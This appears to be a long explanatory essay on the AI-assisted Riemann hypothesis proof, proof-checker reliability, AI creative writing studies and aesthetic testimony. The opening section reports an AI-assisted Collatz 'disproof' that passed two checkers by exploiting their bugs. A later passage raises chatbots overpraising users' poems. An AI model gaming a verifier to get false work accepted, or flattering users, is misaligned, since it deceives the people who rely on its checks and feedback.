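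The arithmetic assumes that invalid proofs aren't produced by searching for the checker's weak points. An AI that tries anything the checker might accept can find a fault that no human author would have found by accident. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

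Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), found in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof had exploited two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in Nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier, but an older version had accepted the disproof. The Lean team wrote a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving the bug report.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more pessimistic about independent checkers. He knows of no case in which one has caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed, so he doubts that they justify the memory they need. His observation is fair, but nanoda would have caught this error if Kumar had used the current version. A false proof also has to get past every checker, which becomes harder with each one added.

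Using several checkers makes it harder for a false proof to pass only if the checkers don't share faults. One checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote another, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. Claude therefore helped build a checker that later approved one of Claude's own proofs.

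Rubinstein also ran Lean's official kernel and nanoda, and both accepted the proof, so the result does not depend on con-leche alone. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an exported copy that could not execute any code, so the proof files could not interfere with the programs checking them. Claude and the kernels are also unlikely to make the same kind of mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts AI models' statistical methods with the kernel's literal application of rules.

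On the day the proof appeared, before the main checks had finished, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that it was correct at 98% or 99%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran some of those checks, later put the chance of an error at about zero.

Human referees have often had to accept proofs they couldn't fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and were only "99% certain" that it was correct. Hales began a project in 2003 to have a computer check the proof, and finished it in 2014.

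### Were people not good enough?

People tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. This is strong evidence that no one could have proved it with the mathematics of the time, but weaker evidence that no person ever could have. Many leading mathematicians spent little time on the problem because they saw no way to begin. Experts are also bad at judging which problems are within reach. About five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao suggested that a proof would need something beyond current AI and might come in 2050.

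Alpöge also chose the approach that worked, so the case shows that a person and an AI together succeeded where people alone had not. Either of them might have been unable to do it alone.

A few hours after Alpöge released his proof, a rival proof appeared that used no AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on it for almost 12 years, since the first year of his doctorate at Stanford, and had expected to need another year. He was aiming for a broader result than Alpöge's, one that covered the functions in the generalised hypothesis and others. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months. Conrad feared that if they kept quiet, people would conclude that human creativity now required AI. Ravi Vakil, a colleague of Conrad's, posted the 940-page draft on his blog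 and asked other mathematicians to check it.

Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems. The draft was also incomplete. Masullo had left himself a note on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros are. Conrad considered the approach credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said the paper was in no state to submit or circulate. He said it was still far from ready in late November.

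Masullo's draft doesn't yet show that a person can prove the hypothesis without AI. If he completes it, it will show this, and mathematicians will also have a second proof of the theorem, which at least one person understands. Alpöge's proof would still be good evidence that the theorem is true.

People's inability to read Alpöge's proof is a separate and more temporary problem. Reading its 17 million lines at ten seconds each, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take nearly 24 years. But on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take 26 days at the same speed. This version passed all six kernels that Rubinstein used. They also published a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Ten seconds is far too little time to understand a difficult line, but a team of mathematicians could now divide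 the proof among themselves and go through it.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

A person can know that a theorem is true because a reliable checker accepted its proof, but to know why it is true, she has to understand the ideas that make the proof work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, in the days after the release, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

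For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether anyone understands a proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a way to test whether a number n is prime. In Eric Bach's later version, a computer does a simple calculation with each whole number up to 2(ln n)², which means about 954,000 calculations for a 300-digit number. Miller and Bach both had to assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis to prove that the test never mistakes a composite number for a prime. Other methods can give the same certainty without the hypothesis, but anyone who prefers Miller's test can now use it with confidence without thinking about theta lifts. The same is true of many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis.

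The mathematician William Thurston gave the best-known argument that a checked proof is not enough if no one understands it. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he wrote that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to work through more than 1,000 cases. Thurston thought their proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why four colours were enough and couldn't learn that from a long list of cases. He thought the controversy had little to do with whether the proof was correct.

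He also described proving theorems too quickly himself. As a young man he had solved many of the main problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers were hard to learn from, and mathematicians began advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Within a few years most mathematicians working in the field had left, although he thought plenty of interesting work remained. When he later turned to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas and helping others use them.

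In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, applied a similar argument to AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but they regarded solutions as a proxy for understanding and argued that companies harm mathematics by using its famous problems as benchmarks. Thurston's story suggests one way this could happen, since a company can drive mathematicians out of a field much faster than he could. Masullo's lost year is a small example, because he can still finish his proof but can no longer be the first to prove the hypothesis.

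The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for mathematical work to humans. Whether anyone understands a proof is a separate question, since a person might deserve credit for directing the search for a proof she doesn't understand, or might understand a proof she had no part in finding.

The Riemann hypothesis is an especially good example for Thurston and the medallists, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true. The proof turned that assumption into knowledge, which is valuable, but few people learned anything surprising about where the zeros lie. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims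 Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports a similar hope from Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, who said that a proof that was both correct and understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. Alpöge's code may contain the missing entries, but mathematicians have to find them before they can use them.

This suggests that, for a problem like this one, the third step of the common argument (that a good output is all the task is for) is false if the output only guarantees truth. It doesn't follow that Alpöge should have waited until he understood the proof to release it. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Authors are normally expected to understand their proofs partly so that they can answer for mistakes, and here the checkers did that job better than Alpöge could have. Authors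 also have to explain their proofs to others, and Conrad's complaint is stronger there. But Alpöge was open about what he didn't understand, and if he had kept the code private until he did, nobody else could have started working on it.

### Getting ideas out of the proof

Many mathematicians expect understanding to follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities said in their joint statement that they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Tao, one of the medallists, had argued in a lecture that summer that mathematicians should care less about being first and more about digesting proofs. He thought the most valuable stage comes when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

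Mathematicians who want to understand Claude's Lean proof have better material to work with than biologists who want to learn about folding from AlphaFold, because they can examine every step of the proof, even though how Claude found it remains opaque. They can also weaken an assumption, rerun the checker and see which steps fail.

The proof's overall plan is already clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides it into three parts.

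- The first part is a bound on a weighted count of primes, measured against its expected value. For any small ε, and for starting points Y as large as one likes, the excess for certain combinations of these counts is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2).
- The second part shows that a zero to the right of 1/2 would break the bound. Suppose there were one with a real part of 0.6. It would make the count swing above and below its expected value by amounts that grow like x^0.6. With ε = 0.01 the bound is x^0.59, which is smaller for large x, so the zero cannot exist.
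- The third part uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, its zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line where the real part is 1/2. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

The second and third parts use fairly familiar methods. Almost all the difficulty is in the first, which uses the chains of theta lifts. In a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, Michael Rubinstein tries to put that part into the language of classical number theory. He reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Readers of the guide can therefore see why the bound would be enough and much of how it is built, but they still have to rely on Lean's check for the hardest steps.

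On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb, she drew on Sernau's shorter proof and Rubinstein's guide, and left out most of the technical detail to show the central mechanism. Getting from 17 million lines of code to six pages by a human author had taken 12 days. If other number theorists can use the note to explain the argument to their students, or to prove something new, that will be better evidence that people understand the proof than the note's short length.

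Fermat's Last Theorem went through these stages in the opposite order. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, and mathematicians studied and taught it for three decades before Claude translated it into Lean in 2026. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that the translation took 11 days. The 13 million lines didn't make the theorem harder to understand, because people could still read Wiles's proof. So the length of a Lean proof is a poor guide to how difficult its ideas are, and a short explanation of the Riemann proof may well exist.

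Other people have used AI to turn the Riemann proof into ordinary mathematical prose. Root.cz describes one reconstruction of 1,687 pages and another, by Naskręcki, of 1,155. No independent reviewer has fully checked either. Lean checked only the code, so it would not have caught a wrong sentence in these documents. Such a mistake would be no reason to doubt the theorem, but a student might spend a week trying to understand an argument that the proof doesn't contain.

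## Do the conditions apply to making creative work?

The two conditions, that people are not good enough and that the AI's outputs are trustworthy, apply to some creative work much as they do in science. Translations, advertisements and special effects in films, for example, have to meet a standard that an outsider can apply. It is harder to say what either condition would require for poems, novels and paintings. No program can show that a line of a poem is wrong, the way a proof checker can reject a false step in a proof, so researchers mostly have to ask people what they prefer.

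### Creative work with an outside standard

Some creative work has a clear goal that the result can be checked against. A translation has to keep the meaning of the original. If a German contract gives a tenant 30 days and the English version gives her three, anyone who reads both languages can find the mistake. An advertisement has to sell something. Suppose a shop shows each of two advertisements to 10,000 people, and 200 buy after seeing one and 250 after seeing the other. If the advertisements were equally effective, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. A film effect has to match a plan. If the director wants a stuntman's safety wire removed, anyone who watches the shot can see whether it is still there.

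An artist may be excellent at painting wires out of film and still be too slow. Two minutes of film contain 2,880 frames, so an artist who needs two minutes per frame will take 96 hours. If the studio needs the shot tomorrow, the first condition holds. The output is trustworthy if the wire is gone and nothing else has changed, and a supervisor can check most of this by watching the shot.

These standards rarely cover the whole job. A novel's translator also has to preserve its jokes and rhythm, and two good translators will do this differently. A program could get every date right and still ruin the jokes, so its factual accuracy is little evidence of how well it handles style. Similarly, the shop's test measures sales but doesn't count the customers who later feel cheated.

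### Not good enough compared with whom?

Someone who says that people are not good enough at writing poems may mean that one person lacks skill or that human poetry as a whole falls short. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes the philosopher Margaret Boden's similar distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. A wedding guest who has never written a poem only needs one that is new to her and her friends.

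There is good evidence that some writers do less well alone than with AI help. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some writers had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning anything about the use of AI. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, a measure of how well the story suited its audience and its potential to become a publishable book.

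The gains went mainly to the less creative writers. Before the task, Doshi and Hauser asked everyone to list ten words as different from each other as possible. Among people who did badly on this test, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and ratings of how well they wrote by up to 26.6%. It made little difference to those who did best. The word test is a rough measure of creativity, but these results suggest that the first condition can hold for one writer and not for another with the same assignment.

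A shortfall in human art as a whole is much harder to define. Everyone agreed on what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians knew they had failed for 167 years to find one. Poets have had no comparable shared goal. A critic can complain that her own age has produced little good art, but she may be overlooking some. Ismayilzada and colleagues point out that the public recognised the value of Bach and Van Gogh only long after their deaths.

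The claim is more plausible when it is about quantity. No group of authors could write a new bedtime story every night for each of a million children. This is a shortage of writers' time, similar to a shortage of radiologists.

*Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares a model with a chosen group of people instead of defining creativity directly. Under this approach, a model is as creative as 19th-century painters if an evaluator can't distinguish its work from that of a plausible new member of the group. E₀ is the share of sampled painters whom the model fails to imitate, and δ is the highest acceptable failure rate. If E₀ is below δ, a sample of at least ln(1/t) / (2(δ − E₀)²) painters is enough to conclude, with a probability of at least 1 − t, that the model meets the standard. For a failure rate of 10% in the sample, a limit of 20% and t = 5%, 150 painters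 are enough.

Under this definition, anyone who makes such a claim must say which people she means. But passing the test would only show that a model equals that group, which is no evidence that the group was inadequate. Similarly, if a model could pass for a typical painter of 1850, there would be no particular reason to expect it to produce Impressionism.

### Blind comparisons

In a blind comparison, people judge works without knowing who made them. The best-known example with poetry is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, which Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published in 2024. According to Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, they chose five short poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five short poems that ChatGPT 3.5 produced in each poet's style,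 regardless of quality.

In one experiment, participants guessed whether a person or ChatGPT had written each poem and did slightly worse than chance. In the other, participants rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the ratings from the 230 people who had no information about who or what wrote the poems. These people rated how good the poems were on a seven-point scale, giving the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18.

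Davis objects to the word "indistinguishable". He found that a simple rule correctly identifies about 88% of both the human and the AI poems. The rule is to attribute a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas in which the lines rhyme in pairs or alternately. The participants, most of whom rarely read poetry, didn't know to look for this. Davis thinks they would have done very well if they had first seen five examples of each kind.

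Comparing AI with professional-level writers is a harder test. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works.

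The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI. No writer judged her own work. The table shows roughly how often each group chose the AI passage.

| Question and type of AI | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Better written: fine-tuned GPT-4o | 58% | 70% |
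| Closer to the author's style: prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style: fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 80% |

The figures for prompted models are converted from odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so if readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))². For trained writers judging the quality of prompted text, they report a ratio of 0.13 and describe it as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing. This ratio means that the writers chose the human passage about 73% of the time.

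Fine-tuning clearly made a large difference. But the researchers took the content of each passage from a real one by the author, so neither the writers nor the models had to make up what happened. The fine-tuned model was trained on everything the author had published, while the writers had 20 samples. It was also compared only with other imitators, and doing better than a graduate student imitating Han Kang doesn't show that it writes as well as Han Kang.

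Later comparisons suggest something similar. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which used 28 expert writers and 131 general readers as judges, also concludes that a model can write at an expert level when fine-tuned on high-quality books. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared passages, and 54% preferred the AI-written ones.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories pass through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. A different person handled each stage of the all-human stories, and a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage of the all-AI ones. Readers rated the AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human stories 4.35. The human contributors were paid volunteers. Six strangers passing a story along may do worse than one person who knows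 how the story will develop.

All these models are from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much more capable, so readers would probably choose AI writing more often today than these results suggest.

### What a preference score shows about quality

A preference score shows what certain people chose from certain works under certain conditions. A greetings-card company may need no other evidence, because its customers, like the raters, will read the verse once and choose quickly. The score is weaker evidence about a poem meant to be reread for years.

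Porter and Machery think people preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand, while the human poems rewarded closer study. Davis agrees, and adds that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem can be perfectly reasonable. He still thinks a Walt Whitman poem in the experiment is incomparably better than ChatGPT's imitation, and that this is close to an objective truth.

Readers made surprising choices long before AI. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the poets' names. Davis quotes George Orwell's account, in which some students praised a sentimental ballad and dismissed a sonnet by John Donne. The students may have been poor judges, or Donne's reputation may depend partly on his name, but their opinions alone can't settle which.

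Agreement among judges can help where there is no outside standard. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured it with kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. When judging the quality of passages by fine-tuned AI and by people, the trained writers reached 0.67 and the general readers only 0.12. The trained writers chose the AI passage only 58% of the time but often agreed on which passage in a pair was better, so the quality of the particular passage mattered more to them than whether a person or an AI had written it. The general readers chose AI more often overall, but one reader's choice did little to predict another's.

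When experts agree about a piece of writing, it shows that they are responding to something in it that other trained people can also find. Their agreement doesn't prove that the writing is good, since people who attended similar programmes may have learned the same tastes.

An average score is also a poor guide to the best works. Suppose readers would rate human stories at 5 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and AI stories at 6, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Someone who reads a story at random would do better, on average, to draw it from the AI stories. But if the ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 human stories would score about 9.9 and the best of 1,000 AI stories about 7.0. A reader who uses reviews and prizes to find the best stories would therefore do better with the human ones.

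### When people see a label

Telling people that AI made a work often, but not always, lowers their opinion of it. In Porter and Machery's experiment, other participants saw the same ten poems labelled as the work of either a named poet or an AI program. Chen and colleagues calculate that the poets' names raised the ratings by 0.81 points, nearly three-quarters of the gap between ratings of the AI and human poems among people who saw no label.

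For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 ways. They showed 556 people pairs of passages, one by Queneau in English translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style, such as Cockney or a dream. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels shifted their choices by 13.7 percentage points. It shifted the choices of thirteen AI models that did the same task by 34.3 points.

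The question was only about style, so the author's identity should not have affected the answer. Some of the shift may have come from prestige, because the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only tested AI judges that way.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. They gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude, labelled as written by a human, labelled as written by an AI, or unlabelled. On a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the average was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. With so few readers, the true gap between the two labels could plausibly be from about 0.2 points in AI's favour to 0.6 points against it. Readers who were positive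 about AI were much more willing to recommend the AI-labelled stories than readers who were not, so opposite reactions may have partly cancelled out in the average.

The labels did change how long people thought the stories had taken to write. A typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label and six minutes with the AI label. People who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more, though enjoying it might have made them think it took longer.

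A label saying who made a story doesn't change its words, so it can't make the story better written, but it can give readers who care about that a reason to value the story differently. Blind ratings are therefore the better guide to the quality of the text, while labelled ratings better predict how buyers will react to a book sold with an honest label.

### What would make a creative output trustworthy?

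A person can have good or bad reasons to rely on an AI-generated poem, even though a poem can't be correct in the way that a protein structure can. She may want it to express what she intended, contain no copied material, come with an honest account of who made it, and differ from what everyone else is getting.

Only the maker knows what she intended, so she is the best judge of whether an output matches it. But many people start with a vague intention, which the first suggestion can change. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who saw a GPT-4 idea wrote stories about 5% more similar to such ideas than unaided writers did. A writer may believe the finished story is what she wanted because the AI's idea has replaced her own. A film studio can guard against this by comparing an effect with a plan it wrote beforehand, and a novelist could compare her draft with notes she made before using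 the AI.

Copying is harder for the user to detect. When Porter and Machery asked for poems in the style of Chaucer, one of ChatGPT's answers consisted of lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. An imitation of Byron began with his most famous line, and an imitation of Emily Dickinson began with a whole stanza of hers. Davis noticed the copying because the lines are famous, but few readers would recognise a line by an obscure poet.

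Software can find copied wording by comparing an output with existing texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that their fine-tuned models had not repeated passages from the training books. This check doesn't show whether anyone should have trained on the books. Although copyright protects an author's wording but not her style, they argue that American law should not allow companies to imitate her by fine-tuning a model on her books without permission.

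Honest labelling depends on the seller, because buyers are bad at telling whether a person or AI made a work. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by people or AI. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People also tended to think that humans had made the pictures they liked. They were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had named it as their favourite, after adjusting for how human it looked to others and how readily they judged pictures human-made in general.

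Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% named an AI-made picture as their favourite, and most of them believed a person had made it. The participants were readers of one blog, and the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects, so the figures may not hold for the general public.

Detection software isn't a dependable substitute. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the program Pangram detected 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Readers who want to know whether a person wrote a novel may have to rely on the publisher's word, as the buyers of Bob Dylan's "hand-signed" book did.

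### Are AI outputs all the same?

Someone who reads a single AI-written poem can't tell whether the model has produced nearly the same poem for a thousand other people. To find out, she would have to compare many outputs. Researchers do this by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists.

Using this method, Doshi and Hauser found that stories by writers with access to AI ideas were closer to the average story in their group. The shift was modest, about 9% to 11% of the range among unaided stories. These writers took only an opening idea from GPT-4 and wrote the stories themselves.

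Li and colleagues found a much larger difference when AI wrote the entire story. On a diversity scale where 0 means that stories are identical in meaning, the human stories scored 0.53 and the AI stories 0.19. Two AI stories written separately from the same prompt were both about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. One human story from that prompt was about an AI's first experience of consciousness, and another was about scientists who fear that an AI will wake up.

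In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models also produce similar work. They gave models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between responses from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

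*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers are weaker evidence of sameness than they seem. Any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains much of the measured similarity, but not all of it.

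Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody gave people the same requests. A thousand people asked for a metaphor about time might also choose a river more often than anything else. Schaeffer and colleagues did find strong concentration in their own sample of 15 newer models, where 80.5% of 750 responses included a river. Other responses included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. They also showed that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied responses.

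This is useful to someone who wants an unusual poem, because she can ask for 20 metaphors and reject the common ones. Jiang and colleagues also want developers to change how they train models, so that users get variety without asking for it. Many users won't ask, since they can't tell from a single good answer that others have received it too.

### Why a gain for each writer can be a loss for readers

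Imagine 100 writers who each write one story for a magazine. Without AI, each is equally likely to use any of 50 plots. With AI, each writes a better story but chooses from only five of those plots. If nobody uses AI, the magazine receives about 43 different plots on average. If one writer starts using it, the average doesn't change, because her new plot is as likely as her old one to duplicate someone else's. If half of them use AI, the average falls to about 34, and if all of them do, it falls to five.

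Each writer has a good reason to use AI whatever the others do, because it improves her own story and her choice has little effect on the overall variety of stories. Readers lose the most when that variety shrinks, and they can't trace the loss to any one writer. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off. In the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*, they add that writers who get better ratings for AI-inspired work have an incentive to use AI more, which could reduce variety further.

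How much the loss of variety matters depends on how people will use the work. Wedding guests will hear only one poem that day, so it hardly matters to them if another couple's poem has the same metaphor. A magazine editor or a film festival needs works that differ from each other. So an editor might reasonably restrict AI even if she thought it improved every story.

The loss is also avoidable. In the example, it would disappear if different writers' AI systems suggested different plots, or if writers chose their own plots and used AI to improve their sentences.

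### What people keep for themselves

Li and colleagues tested how to divide the work by putting a person into one role in an otherwise automated process. When a person wrote the plan and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied, and they stayed more varied after two rounds of AI revision. Having a person make the revisions also added variety but lowered the creativity ratings. Having a person write or review the first draft added much less variety. These results fit the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combining people with AI worked better for creating things than for making decisions.

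Professional writers may want to divide the work differently. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and said that great characters, plots and endings are none of these things. Her criticism is a reason for them to write the prose themselves as well as plan it. This reason is weaker for fine-tuned models, which used fewer clichés and produced passages that trained writers often preferred. But a novelist who values writing her own sentences still has reason to do so.

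American screenwriters negotiated an agreement that let them hand parts of their work to AI but left that choice to them. In 2023 their union, the Writers Guild of America, went on strike for nearly five months, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a writer could use AI if the studio consented, but the studio couldn't require it. The studio also had to tell writers if any material it gave them was AI-generated.

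Some writers have relied on AI more than their readers knew. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a fantasy author who asked an AI for a passage in another writer's style and accidentally left the prompt in the published novel.

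## Can an AI's verdict on art replace seeing the work for oneself?

Someone who hears from a friend that a film is three hours long can believe it and repeat it. But if the friend says the film is beautiful, it seems wrong to tell other people so on the friend's word alone. "It's beautiful, but I haven't seen it" sounds odd, while "It's three hours long, but I haven't seen it" doesn't. Philosophers call the friend's verdict aesthetic testimony. If people can't take a friend's word that a film is beautiful, they may not be able to take an AI's word either.

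The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces the debate to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1790 that when a man sees no beauty in a poem, even the praise of a hundred other people "will not force his innermost agreement". Kant thought other people's pleasure in a thing is no basis for calling it beautiful. In 1980 Richard Wollheim stated a similar idea as the acquaintance principle, which holds that judgements of aesthetic value must come from first-hand experience of the object, and that one person cannot pass them to another "except within very narrow limits".

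Taken literally, the principle is too strict. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, points out that someone who has never read a Chinese poem can justifiably believe that there are great ones. People also judge from photographs that Audrey Hepburn was beautiful. A defender could limit the principle to particular works and count a good photograph as experience of its subject. The amended principle would still rule out judging a work from an AI's verdict alone, since the verdict gives no experience of the work.

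### Hopkins's two explanations

Robert Hopkins distinguishes two explanations of what is wrong with relying on aesthetic testimony. Either testimony can't give a person knowledge that something is beautiful, or it can, but a norm forbids her to use it to form her own view.

Some philosophers who deny that testimony can give someone knowledge of a film's beauty think there are no facts about beauty to know. But then seeing the film wouldn't give that knowledge either, so this doesn't explain why seeing it is better. Others think that every beautiful thing is beautiful in its own way, because of details that no general rule covers. On their view, only someone who has seen a painting fully understands the claim that it is beautiful. Malcolm Budd replies that a person can understand and believe that something is green without having seen its exact shade.

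Hopkins prefers the explanation that appeals to a norm. Under one norm he considers, a person has no right to an aesthetic belief unless she grasps the grounds for it. She would have to notice how the lighting and pace make the film beautiful, which normally means watching it. Critics find it strange that a norm could forbid people to believe something they are in a position to know.

On either explanation, greater accuracy wouldn't let an AI's verdict replace seeing the work. Suppose the AI had been right about 999 of the last 1,000 films. If knowing that a film is beautiful requires seeing it, a user couldn't know from the AI's verdict that the next one was beautiful. If a norm forbids borrowed judgements, she might be able to know it that way, but she still shouldn't adopt the AI's judgement as her own.

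### Is the trouble only bad judges?

Optimists think people can legitimately form aesthetic judgements from testimony. One of them, Aaron Meskin, argues that people are reluctant to do so because reliable judges are hard to find. People often praise art insincerely to seem cultured, or without knowing enough to judge it well.

If Meskin is right, an AI proven reliable could remove the problem. It has no reputation for good taste to protect, and it can draw on more novels than any critic could read. But it might have other faults. A chatbot trained to please its users may overpraise their poems, which would make its verdict no more useful than a polite friend's.

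Fileva is also an optimist. Her example comes from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*, in which an untalented violin teacher, Miss Beevor, thinks her pupil Cordelia is gifted. A famous teacher, Hans Fechter, hears Cordelia play and is appalled. Fileva argues that Miss Beevor may believe him simply because he says so, since he is better qualified to judge. She also distinguishes believing a verdict from asserting it. Someone who had never heard Cordelia play would mislead others by announcing that her playing was mediocre, since this would imply having heard it. But "Fechter says it's mediocre, and I believe him" sounds natural.

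Fileva wouldn't extend this to a randomly chosen person, so we would first need evidence that an AI was more like Fechter than like Miss Beevor. That evidence may be hard to get. The philosopher Wallbank argues that the real problem with aesthetic testimony is that nobody can test the judges properly. If a viewer and an AI agree about ten films, she learns that its taste resembles hers, but not that either has good taste. But the same doubt applies to her own judgement, so it isn't a reason to prefer her verdict to the AI's.

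### Choosing what to see

People already let software choose films for them. They watch what a streaming service recommends, and nobody thinks this is improper. They rely on friends' recommendations, restaurant reviews and Rotten Tomatoes scores in the same way.

Relying on an AI to choose what to see requires very little evidence. Suppose a viewer enjoys half the films she picks at random and 70% of those a service recommends. If she watches 50 films a year, she will enjoy about ten more by following the service, and each bad recommendation wastes only an evening. She doesn't need to believe a film is beautiful before she watches it.

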